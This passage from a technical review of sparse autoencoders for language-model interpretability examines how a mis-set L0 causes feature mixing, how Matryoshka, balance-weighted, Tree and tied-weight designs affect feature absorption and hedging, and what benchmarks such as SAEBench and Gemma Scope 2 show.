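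Outside these idealised cases, good reconstruction is still weak evidence that the latents are right. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and used SAEs whose 3,200 latents and L0 of 20 matched the data. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance as the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, but their latents matched those features less well. The SAEs were evidently using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error.

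*Sparse but Wrong* makes the stronger claim that, at low L0, training moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with five features at right angles to each other, each present in 40% of inputs, so inputs contain two on average. One feature, $f_0$, is positively correlated with the other four, but none of the five implies another.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that any change would come from the loss rather than an unlucky start. The latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of $f_0$. When the researchers made the correlation negative, the component became negative, and without any correlation the latents did not mix features. Stronger correlations and a lower L0 both increased the mixing. Below an L0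 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

The negative components may be the worse problem in practice, because most concepts in language are unrelated. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Someone who steers a model by adding that latent's direction would also subtract Harry Potter, and a negative amount of Harry Potter may not correspond to anything the model has ever represented.

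Their larger model has 50 features with random correlations in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11, so an average input contains 11 features. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most common features were especially bad. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned wrong directions, but many of its latents were still correct.

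The researchers then built an SAE from the true features and limited its L0 to 5. On 100,000 samples, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents. The correct dictionary can use only 5 of the 11 features, so its reconstruction omits the rest. A mixed latent adds some of each feature that usually accompanies the one it tracks, which is wrong on some inputs but reduces the average error.

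At every L0 below 11, the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE built from the true features, so a sparsity–reconstruction curve would lead a researcher to reject the correct SAE. The correct SAE has no such disadvantage at a high enough L0, so the curve wouldn't mislead someone who knew the true L0 and looked only there. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, and researchers usually compare SAEs at low values.

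### What the theorems prove

The paper's first theorem on mixing covers two orthogonal features and an SAE that has two latents but can use only one at a time. The SAE is tied, meaning that each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction, and it has no biases. Latent 2 points along $f_2$. Latent 1 points along $\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2$, scaled to length 1, so $\alpha = 1$ is the correct solution. If $f_1$ occurs alone with probability $P_1$, both features occur together with probability $P_{12}$, and each has strength 1 when present, the expected error is

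$$\frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$, the expected reconstruction error is 0.4 for the correct solution and about 0.15 at $\alpha = 0.6$. By the theorem, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes the two features whenever they sometimes occur together.

The second theorem extends this to any number of orthogonal features and to a TopK SAE. Consider the inputs on which latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ is not among the top $k$. Call their probability $P(A)$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If latent $i$ now takes on a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$'s direction, the error on these inputs is

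$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2},$$

which falls at a rate of $2m_i m_j$ as $\varepsilon$ starts to increase from zero. On all other inputs, the change in the error is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for a small enough $\varepsilon$. The slope of the total error at the correct dictionary is therefore

$$-2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0.$$

So when such inputs exist, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it despite a lucky initialisation.

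For a TopK SAE, the condition holds whenever any input has more than $k$ active features. Setting $k$ to the average number of active features doesn't prevent this, since some inputs will exceed the average. BatchTopK can give those inputs more latents, which may be why it recovered the toy features exactly when its L0 matched the average.

The proof doesn't explain all of the experimental results. Active features have positive strengths, so $m_i m_j$ is always positive and the proof gives only positive mixing, even between independent features. But in the five-feature model, independent features didn't mix and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. The paper attributes the negative direction to the correlation, but the formula doesn't support this. The difference probably comes from the biases. A trained SAE can put a feature's average contribution into its decoder bias, so its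 latents only have to correct for the feature's deviation from that average when they fire. That deviation is roughly zero for an independent feature and negative for a negatively correlated one.

### Decoder similarity as a warning sign

If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to look for a wrong L0 without knowing the true features. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

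$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

A third theorem explains this for an ideal case. Suppose each latent tracks its own feature and all these features are at right angles, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. If latents $i$ and $j$ then take on shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of another feature, their cosine similarity becomes $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses absolute values, negative mixing raises it too.

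In the model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to the right value when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which forces them to overlap. When the SAE had only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The right L0 therefore depends on the dictionary's width, and even at that L0 the narrow SAE mixed in some of the features it had no latent for.

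For language models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens, using layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. In Llama, the measure had a clear minimum. In Gemma, it was nearly flat over a long range of L0 values. As L0 decreased, both curves reached an elbow at about 200 and then rose steeply. Sparse probing results were also best at an L0 of about 200.

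On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Above those values, probing got worse in both designs, but less so in JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. When they projected inputs onto the decoder directions of a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing. However, there was also a new group of large projections.

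Agreement with probing is the main evidence that the elbow means something in a real model, but the probes on layer 12 could use 16 latents, so a concept could be spread over several latents without lowering the score much. In Chanin's audit on synthetic data, the accuracy of 16-latent probes for single features had a rank correlation of +0.49 with how closely the decoder directions matched the true features, but −0.22 with how accurately individual latents fired. The best L0 for a 16-latent probe may therefore not be the best one for using a single latent as a detector.

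Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge other limits of the measure. Because some curves have a broad minimum, it is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best value. It agrees imperfectly with probing, particularly at high L0, and calculating it requires a series of trained SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models.

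Letting L0 fall too low during such a search is risky. In the model with 50 features, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong latents. An L0 that is too high also does damage, but the SAE seems to recover from it more easily.

### Would the right L0 also cure absorption?

The mixing described in *Sparse but Wrong* can occur whenever features are correlated and too few latents are active, whereas absorption needs a parent feature and a child feature, or a relationship close to that. Mixing also adds features to the reconstruction that are sometimes absent from the input, which absorption doesn't do in a strict hierarchy.

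At low L0, though, the two can have the same result. In the numerical example for the first theorem, $P_1$ and $P_{12}$ are both 0.4 and $f_2$ never occurs alone, so $f_1$ is the parent and $f_2$ the child. With latent 2 kept along $f_2$, mixing the child into the parent's latent gives an error of about 0.15. Full absorption, with latent 1 along $f_1$ and latent 2 along $f_1 + f_2$, gives zero error, which is lower than the error of either the correct dictionary or the mixed one.

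Whether a higher L0 removes the incentive to absorb depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. In a BatchTopK SAE, absorption no longer lowers the loss once enough latents can be active to represent every feature present. But in a strict hierarchy, the faithful dictionary doesn't have a lower loss than the absorbed one either, so training could still end with absorption. An L1 or L0 penalty adds to the loss whenever the redundant latent is active, whatever the L0, so some incentive remains.

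Language models also probably have many more features than any real SAE has latents, so the SAE can nearly always use a slot freed by absorption to reduce error elsewhere. At a higher L0, the freed slot goes to something less important, which weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it.

*Sparse but Wrong* doesn't test this directly, since its toy features have no hierarchy and its language model sweeps don't measure absorption. *SynthSAEBench* has hierarchies, and its SAEs have L0s both above and below the data's true L0 of 34. As L0 rose, recall improved and precision fell, and no SAE design got a mean F1 above about 0.88 at any L0. Linear probes reached 0.974 on the same kind of data, so the information was there. But these SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so part of the shortfall must come from the narrow dictionary, and F1 doesn't separate that from absorption.

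Ghosh and colleagues' absorption scores for layer 12 of Gemma fit the idea that the type of sparsity matters. Their ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents had about eight times the absorption of the BatchTopK SAE of the same width, even though the ReLU SAE's L0 was higher (271 versus 160) and above the range that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for this layer.

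## Do Matryoshka dictionaries escape the trade-off?

A Matryoshka SAE is an SAE whose first few thousand latents must reconstruct the input without the rest. This makes it harder for a narrow latent to fire in place of a general one. Escaping the trade-off between sparsity and absorption could mean having less absorption than a flat SAE at the same L0, having absorption that no longer rises as L0 falls, or reducing absorption without making anything else worse.

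The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption at the same L0 is strong, at least for first-letter features. Absorption also rises little until L0 falls below about 40. But Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse, take longer to train and probably mix correlated features in their early latents.

### The nested loss

Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and train several overlapping dictionaries at once. Their main SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 65,536 latents and five nested levels, which contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The encoder runs once. The decoder then produces five reconstructions, and the loss adds up their errors:

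$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the active latents among the first $m$. The loss also includes the usual minor term for dead latents. The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, while latents after number 30,720 affect only the last one. Training therefore tends to put general, frequent concepts early and specific ones late.

The $\delta$ proof shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the inner level and the latent for "short" is outside it. On the word "short", the input is $f_1 + f_2$, but the inner level can output only $(1-\delta)f_1$. Its squared error is

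$$\|f_1 + f_2 - (1-\delta)f_1\|_2^2 = 1 + \delta^2.$$

The 1 is unavoidable because the inner level has no latent for "short". Absorption adds the $\delta^2$. This second term doesn't arise in a flat SAE, because the latent for "short" supplies whatever the general latent leaves out.

With two levels and an L1 penalty on each, absorption reduces the penalty by $\lambda\delta$ per level on such an input. The loss therefore changes by $\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta$, which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the general latent keeps 90% of its strength on "short". In a flat SAE, any positive $\lambda$ favours complete absorption.

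The Gemma SAEs use BatchTopK, so absorption helps by freeing a slot for another latent. But complete absorption adds an error of 1 at every level that contains the parent's latent but not the child's, and up to four of the five levels can meet this condition. It lowers the loss only if the extra latent reduces the summed error by more than the total added across these levels.

The protection also works only when the parent and child latents are in different levels. Within one level, the parent is no better protected than in a flat SAE. The last group has 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary, and a fairly rare parent could end up there with all of its children. A very common child could instead end up in the innermost level with its parent. The latent for "the" is probably there together with the one for "starts with T", and the nested loss wouldn't stop it from absorbing the "starts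 with T" feature on that word. This would hardly affect the absorption score, which weights all words equally, even though "the" makes up a large share of ordinary text.

### A toy tree and the word "Lily"

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does. They trained a flat ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. They drew the sizes of the Matryoshka SAE's nested levels at random at each training step.

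When a child feature was present, its parent's latent still fired in the Matryoshka SAE but not in the flat SAE. Each of the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also matched one true feature, with only small traces of others. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because only the Matryoshka SAE had a sparsity penalty that adjusted itself to reach the true L0 of about 1.23. That difference probably doesn't explain the result, since a flat SAE should show absorption at any penalty when the hierarchy is strict.

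The researchers then returned to the model of children's stories, where the latent for female words in a flat dictionary of 1,000 latents had stopped firing on "Lily". They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity. It had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female words still fired on both names. Greater width should have made such failures to fire worse, so this is a good demonstration that general and specific latents can coexist, though it is a single example that the researchers picked to illustrate the method.

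### Less absorption at the same L0

For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 with 500 million tokens. They compared them with the flat SAEs from SAEBench, using the same data in the same order. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Main latents per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

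A gap of 0.44 in absorption is far too large to be noise. Splitting can't explain it either, because extra main latents tend to lower measured absorption, and the BatchTopK SAE has three times as many but still has much higher absorption.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven architectures in SAEBench, and that they generally led on 1-sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL for L0 values between 40 and 200. Their SCR scores generally improved as dictionaries grew, unlike those of most flat designs. The case for choosing a Matryoshka SAE is therefore stronger for large dictionaries than for small ones.

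These two studies share two authors and the same flat SAEs, so they aren't independent confirmations. Their absorption results also come from tests on first letters, mostly in one layer of one language model.

Bussmann and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need labelled concepts. They trained a small "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE to see how well a few shared components could explain them. The meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the original dictionary and used four at a time on average. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, it explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. So the Matryoshka latents share less with one another, as one would expect if fewer of them carried a parent's direction. But 42% is still a lot of shared structure, and the test can't distinguish absorption from composition or from legitimate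 similarity between concepts.

### Does absorption still rise as L0 falls?

Bussmann and colleagues trained their Gemma SAEs at L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 and report that the nested loss reduces absorption across a wide range of sparsity. However, absorption could be lower than in the baselines at each L0 and still vary with L0.

Absorption can't be negative, so if it is 0.05 at an L0 of 40, it can have risen by at most 0.05 from its value at any higher L0. By comparison, absorption in Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs of about the same width rose by 0.17 when L0 fell from 160 to 80. Matryoshka SAEs therefore nearly avoid the rise on this measure between L0s of 320 and 40.

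There is no such limit below 40, and there are reasons to expect absorption to increase somewhat. With an L1 penalty, the calculation above gives more absorption as the penalty rises. With BatchTopK, a free slot is worth more when there are fewer of them. Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption further at low L0 with a variant described below, so their standard design must still have had some. Karvonen and colleagues single out Matryoshka SAEs as different when discussing how absorption changes with width, but not when discussing L0.

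### Costs in reconstruction, training and explanation

The loss of two percentage points in variance explained occurs because the method reduces absorption, which is an efficient way to reconstruct an input with few latents. The effect on the language model is smaller. Bussmann and colleagues found that, at higher L0 values, the model predicted text about as well with a Matryoshka reconstruction as with a BatchTopK one. Karvonen and colleagues rank the Matryoshka design fifth of seven on reconstruction below an L0 of 100, ahead of only P-anneal and ReLU. Most of the differences between designs shrink at L0 values between 100 and 500.

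Training a Matryoshka SAE with five levels takes about 50% longer than training a standard SAE. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that each training step took about 25% longer with three levels. Either takes less compute than training a separate SAE of each size, and a user can later cut the dictionary down to one of its inner levels.

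The two groups got different results on how easy the latents are to explain. Bussmann and colleagues found explanation scores comparable to those of BatchTopK SAEs. Peter and Søgaard trained TopK SAEs on layer 2 of the same model and had a language model predict how strongly each latent would fire, a harder task than predicting whether it fires at all. The Matryoshka latents did worse than those of an ordinary TopK SAE, though about as well as Gemma Scope's. They also did slightly worse in a fuzzing test. Peter and Søgaard trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as Bussmann and colleagues used, so longer training might narrow the gap.

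Explanation quality also depended on the level. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost. An average over the whole dictionary therefore understates the explanation quality of the general latents, which the nested loss is meant to protect.

The advantages of Matryoshka SAEs disappear in some settings. Above an L0 of 200, Karvonen and colleagues often found no benefit from the Matryoshka design, and the best 1-sparse probing results came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents. This is likely because flat SAEs absorb less at a high L0, which leaves less absorption for the Matryoshka design to prevent. Matryoshka SAEs also showed no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160m.

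Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on a small model trained on chess games, where researchers can read the features that matter directly off the board. Matryoshka SAEs represented the board no better than other designs up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse above that. This may be because the facts in that test don't form the kind of hierarchy in which absorption occurs.

Changes to the design show the trade-off more directly. The next table compares Bussmann and colleagues' standard version, which has five equally weighted levels, with variants they trained on 200 million tokens.

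| Change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels | Loss recovered | Absorption, SCR |
| Ten levels | Absorption, slightly | Loss recovered, explanation score |
| Less weight on the smaller levels | Language model's loss | Absorption, SCR |
| Later levels can't change earlier latents | Absorption at low L0 | Loss recovered, sparse probing, SCR |

None of the four improved every measure. More pressure on the inner levels reduced absorption but worsened reconstruction, and less pressure did the opposite. Bussmann and colleagues settled on five equal levels as a reasonable compromise.

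### The feature-hedging objection

Chanin and colleagues argue in *Feature Hedging* that Matryoshka training replaces absorption with hedging. Each inner level has to reconstruct the whole input with a small dictionary, so it is in effect a narrow SAE, and hedging is worst in narrow SAEs.

Suppose a level has a latent for a parent feature but none for its child. When both features are present, the reconstruction lacks the child's direction. If the parent's latent points slightly towards the child, it recovers part of that direction but adds a small error whenever the parent occurs alone. Because the loss squares the errors, several small errors can add less to the loss than one large one.

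The formula given earlier for two latents of which only one can fire also gives the expected error here, because a missing latent has the same effect on the reconstruction as one that doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues consider a parent that occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with its child in 10%. A latent that represents only the parent has an expected error of 0.10. The best latent has a weight of 0.77 on the parent and 0.23 on the child, and its error is about 0.07. If the two frequencies are swapped, the parent-only latent has an error of 0.30, while the best latent is an almost equal mixture with an error of about 0.05. A sparsity penalty didn't move the minimum in either case, because the child never occurs without the parent and the mixed latent therefore fires no more often than the parent-only latent.

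The researchers then trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The result depended on how the features were related:

| How often $f_2$ occurs | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| Equally often with and without $f_1$ | $f_1$ only |
| In 20% of inputs with $f_1$, never without it | $f_1$ plus some of $f_2$ |
| In 20% of inputs with $f_1$, 10% of those without it | $f_1$ plus some of $f_2$ under a weak L1 penalty, $f_1$ only under a strong one |
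| In 10% of inputs with $f_1$, 20% of those without it | $f_1$ minus some of $f_2$, even under a stronger penalty |

In the strict hierarchy, the component of $f_2$ was about a quarter as large as that of $f_1$, close to the 0.24 that the formula predicts. With a second latent, the SAE learned both features correctly in the two cases where they were correlated but not parent and child. The mixing in those cases was therefore due to the missing latent and not to the correlation alone.

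### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They used the same method as in the stylesheet example, but added 64 latents instead of one, halfway through training on 500 million tokens. When a feature gets its own latent, any old latent that had represented part of that feature should lose that part from its decoder direction. Their "hedging degree" is the average change in the old latents' decoder directions within the space spanned by the new latents, minus the change within a space spanned by random ones.

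In tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it didn't reach zero at any width. L0 had much less effect than width, although very sparse BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more.

The Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues have an innermost level of 2,048 latents, which is within the range where flat SAEs hedge most. In their SAE with 36,864 latents, the first 2,304 made up 6% of the dictionary but accounted for 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token. If those latents mix features, that would affect most of what a researcher sees. With only 22 active latents, the inner level could also have the separate kind of mixing that a low L0 causes.

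However, this evidence is indirect, because Chanin and colleagues measured the hedging degree in flat SAEs, not in the inner levels of Matryoshka SAEs. An inner level isn't quite the same as a narrow SAE, because the errors of the outer levels also shape its latents, and the outer levels have room for the missing features.

The variant in which later levels can't change earlier latents gives a rough idea of what hedging does on its own. Bussmann and colleagues, who were defending the method, found that this variant absorbed less at low L0 but did worse on sparse probing and SCR. This pattern matches the prediction of the hedging argument.

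The absorption score can't answer this question because it measures how much of the parent's direction is missing, and hedging doesn't create such gaps. A "starts with S" latent that also contains a little of "short" fires too strongly on "short". In the example with the 30% and 10% frequencies, the mixed latent supplies about 1.19 times the correct amount of the parent's direction when the child is present. SAEBench scores a word 0 once the main latents supply the full amount, so hedging can even lower the measured absorption. This could explain part of the Matryoshka SAEs' very low score, but probably not a difference as large as 0.44.

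When a latent is used as a detector, absorption causes misses. Hedging in a strict hierarchy causes neither misses nor false alarms, because the parent feature is present whenever its child is. But if two features are only correlated, a latent that mixes them may fire when only the wrong one is present.

### Giving the inner levels less weight

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues suggest letting the two effects cancel out. Their "balance Matryoshka SAE" multiplies the loss of each level $m$ by a weight $\beta_m$. Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost weight to 0 gives a flat SAE.

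They first tried this on a parent with three children, each occurring in 15% of the parent's inputs. The inner level had one latent, and they started training from the correct solution to see where the loss would move the SAE. With an inner weight of 0, the parent's latent showed absorption. When only the inner level's own loss shaped that latent, which corresponds to an infinite weight, it showed hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE stayed close to the correct solution.

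Cancellation is harder when the children differ in frequency. With children in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best single weight was about 0.17. At that weight, the parent's latent still absorbed the rarest child slightly and hedged with the most common one. Real features have children of very different frequencies, so one weight per level is a compromise. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate balance for each latent, but they haven't tested this.

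They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40 and levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. They trained ten SAEs for each multiple, so random variation between runs is less of a concern than in most SAE comparisons.

A multiple of about 0.75 (weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1) gave better results than either the standard Matryoshka design or a flat SAE on TPP, splitting and sparse probing, and absorption remained low. SCR, however, improved with higher multiples. SCR and TPP are supposed to measure much the same thing, and Chanin and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the two disagree.

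This seems to contradict Bussmann and colleagues, who found more absorption and worse SCR in a variant with less weight on the smaller levels. But they made each level's weight proportional to the number of latents it adds. With their usual five levels, that rule gives the innermost loss a seventeenth of the outermost loss's weight, whereas a multiple of 0.75 gives it about a third. A small reduction may relieve hedging, while a large one makes the SAE much like a flat one. The experiments also differ in the size of the inner level. A level of 128 latents should hedge much more than one of 2,048, so the best multiple for the original design may be closer to 1.

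The best defence of the standard Matryoshka design comes from results that Bussmann and colleagues published before the objection about hedging. Removing 20 latents isolated concepts considerably better in Matryoshka SAEs than in flat ones, as measured by both SCR and TPP. If hedging did as much damage as absorption, there should have been no such improvement. Flat SAEs also hedge, even with 65,536 latents, so using them wouldn't avoid the problem. This is a good argument for preferring Matryoshka SAEs at ordinary L0 values, but it doesn't rule out new problems from the nested loss, and the gains from reweighting suggest that there are some.

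### Gemma Scope 2

The largest use of the method so far is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025, which provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models (270 million to 27 billion parameters). In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it used a version of the Matryoshka loss and mentions earlier evidence that this reduces absorption. The team also says it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

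Unlike the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues tested, these use JumpReLU with a penalty that pulls L0 towards a chosen target. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) evaluates them on reconstruction, firing frequency and explanation scores. Its list of open problems includes whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve feature splitting. The release shows that a major laboratory trusts the method, but it doesn't add a measurement of how much absorption the method prevents.

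McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty on latents that fire very often, which may work against general latents. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Some general concepts are more common than that, such as nouns, which make up well over a tenth of ordinary English text. An SAE with this limit can't have one latent that fires on all nouns, so it has to split the concept or leave gaps, regardless of the nested loss.

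Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, a guide to one set of these SAEs, recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks. This range includes the L0 of 40 at which Bussmann and colleagues measured such low absorption. The release also has SAEs with an L0 of 10 to 20, where the evidence for the method is weakest.

### Yellow shovels

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether Gemma Scope 2 latents stay active when a description becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active and some for "yellow" to become active too. The researchers wrote 200 series of phrases, each with a noun and up to five adjectives, inserted them into the sentence "This is a …", and compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives.

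Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents were no longer active. The share rose with more adjectives and often in deeper layers. The main results are for the smallest Gemma 3 model and an SAE with about 16,000 latents from the group with the highest L0, where absorption should be less of a problem. Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar trends in SAEs without Matryoshka training. They conclude that absorption doesn't fully explain the results, because if it did, SAEs designed to prevent it should have behaved differently.

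The conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weak evidence of how well Matryoshka training works. Absorption would require a specific latent that carries the "shovel" direction when the shovel is yellow, and a dictionary of 16,000 latents is unlikely to have one for most such combinations. Similar trends also don't rule out a difference in the amount of absorption. Measuring that would require two SAEs for the same layer with the same width and L0, only one of which used the nested loss.

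Some of the latents should also switch off. For example, a latent for a noun directly after "a" no longer applies once an adjective comes between them. The language model itself may also represent the noun differently in a longer phrase. When Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers, they found that in the middle of the model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active before. The information had evidently been there earlier, and the model may have finished using it.

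The researchers also looked at the encoder's output before the threshold removes small and negative values. For about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier, this value on the noun was close to zero, not strongly negative. They take this to mean that the latent's direction has disappeared and nothing is suppressing it. But complete absorption would also give a value of zero, because in the $\delta$ proof the child's negative contribution exactly cancels the parent's positive one.

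Whatever the cause, the practical problem is the same as with absorption. A latent used to detect shovels can fire on the plain noun but miss the object when the text describes it in more detail. This can happen even in a dictionary with a low absorption score on first letters.

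## Do other dictionary designs reduce absorption without the same costs?

Penalising similar decoder directions removes more than half of the absorption in a BatchTopK SAE while barely worsening reconstruction, and an outside group has repeated this result. But Matryoshka SAEs still have less absorption in nearly every comparison. The evidence for other designs is weaker, and one that chooses latents one at a time had more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE in a language model test.

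### Explicit links between parents and children

A Matryoshka SAE puts general latents before specific ones, but it doesn't record which latent is the parent of which. *Tree SAE* adds these links. Its latents sit in two or four levels, and each latent has at most one direct parent, in an earlier level. A child latent $c$ can fire only if its parent $p$ does:

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

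This rule removes the reward for complete absorption within a linked pair. If the latent for "starts with S" didn't fire on "short", its child couldn't fire either, and the SAE would lose both features. But the parent can fire weakly, so partial absorption is still possible. The rule also doesn't stop a latent from absorbing a feature that isn't among its ancestors in the tree. For example, a "Lily" latent linked to the one for female names can still absorb "starts with L".

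The SAE learns the links during training by regularly moving dead latents to parents whose inputs have a high reconstruction error. It also uses a nested loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE.

Researchers usually look for hierarchies in a trained SAE by checking which latents fire together. One latent counts as another's parent if it fires on nearly all the inputs that activate the other. This check misses absorbed pairs, because an absorbed parent doesn't fire with its child. *Tree SAE* shows that it also produces false matches. In one of the paper's SAEs, latent 1343 fires on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". It also fires weakly whenever latent 15275 does, so the check counts it as that latent's parent, even though latent 15275 responds to words such as "Republican" and "Democrat".

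Similar directions aren't enough to identify a parent either. *Tree SAE* trained a probe to detect when latent 7487, which represents "Monday", fires, then ranked all latents by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe. Latent 4002, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly" as numerical prefixes, ranked second, and the appropriate parent, latent 1343, ranked third. *Tree SAE* therefore counts two latents as a hierarchical pair only if they fire together and both their decoder directions match the child's probe. By this standard, Tree SAEs contained many more hierarchical pairs than other SAEs, but their training favours these same properties.

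The main tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents and four L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs had less absorption than TopK SAEs throughout this range and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs with the same level sizes. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both use a nested loss, so their similar results suggest that this loss prevents most of the absorption and that the links add little.

Tree SAEs also explained more variance than either alternative, and their explanation scores matched those of Matryoshka SAEs, so the design seems to avoid the loss in reconstruction quality. But GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters, far below the 2 billion that SAEBench recommends for its absorption test. Tree SAEs also had more dead latents than the other designs, partly because the researchers chose a training setting that improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. These dead latents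 may make the absorption results look better. No outside group appears to have repeated these tests.

### Tied weights

Absorption in the $\delta$ proof requires the parent's latent to have different encoder and decoder directions, which tied weights prevent. With tied weights, a latent that writes $f_1$ must also detect $f_1$, so it fires whether or not the child feature is present.

The child's latent can't absorb the parent without causing errors either. Suppose it points along $f_1 + f_2$, scaled to length 1. When the parent occurs alone, the child's latent activates at 0.71 and adds $0.5(f_1 + f_2)$ to the output. The parent's latent already adds $f_1$, so the output is $1.5f_1 + 0.5f_2$, for a squared error of 0.5. A negative bias could keep the child's latent from activating on this input, but then the squared error would also be 0.5 when both features occur.

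In Chanin and colleagues' toy model with four features and an L1 penalty, an SAE with tied weights recovers all four directions, as expected, even if the child feature never occurs without its parent. It also recovers all ten directions when there are ten features in nine dimensions, although the overlap between features then prevents perfect reconstruction.

These toy SAEs use ReLU, and the argument doesn't carry over to an SAE that can use only a fixed number of latents per input. Suppose a tied TopK SAE can use only one latent per input, and its two latents point along $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. When the parent occurs alone, the activations are 1 and 0.71, so the SAE keeps the first latent and outputs $f_1$. When both features occur, the activations are 1 and 1.41, so it keeps the second latent and outputs $f_1 + f_2$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the one-latent limit leaves the parent's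 latent inactive whenever the child is present, which is the same gap that an untied encoder would create.

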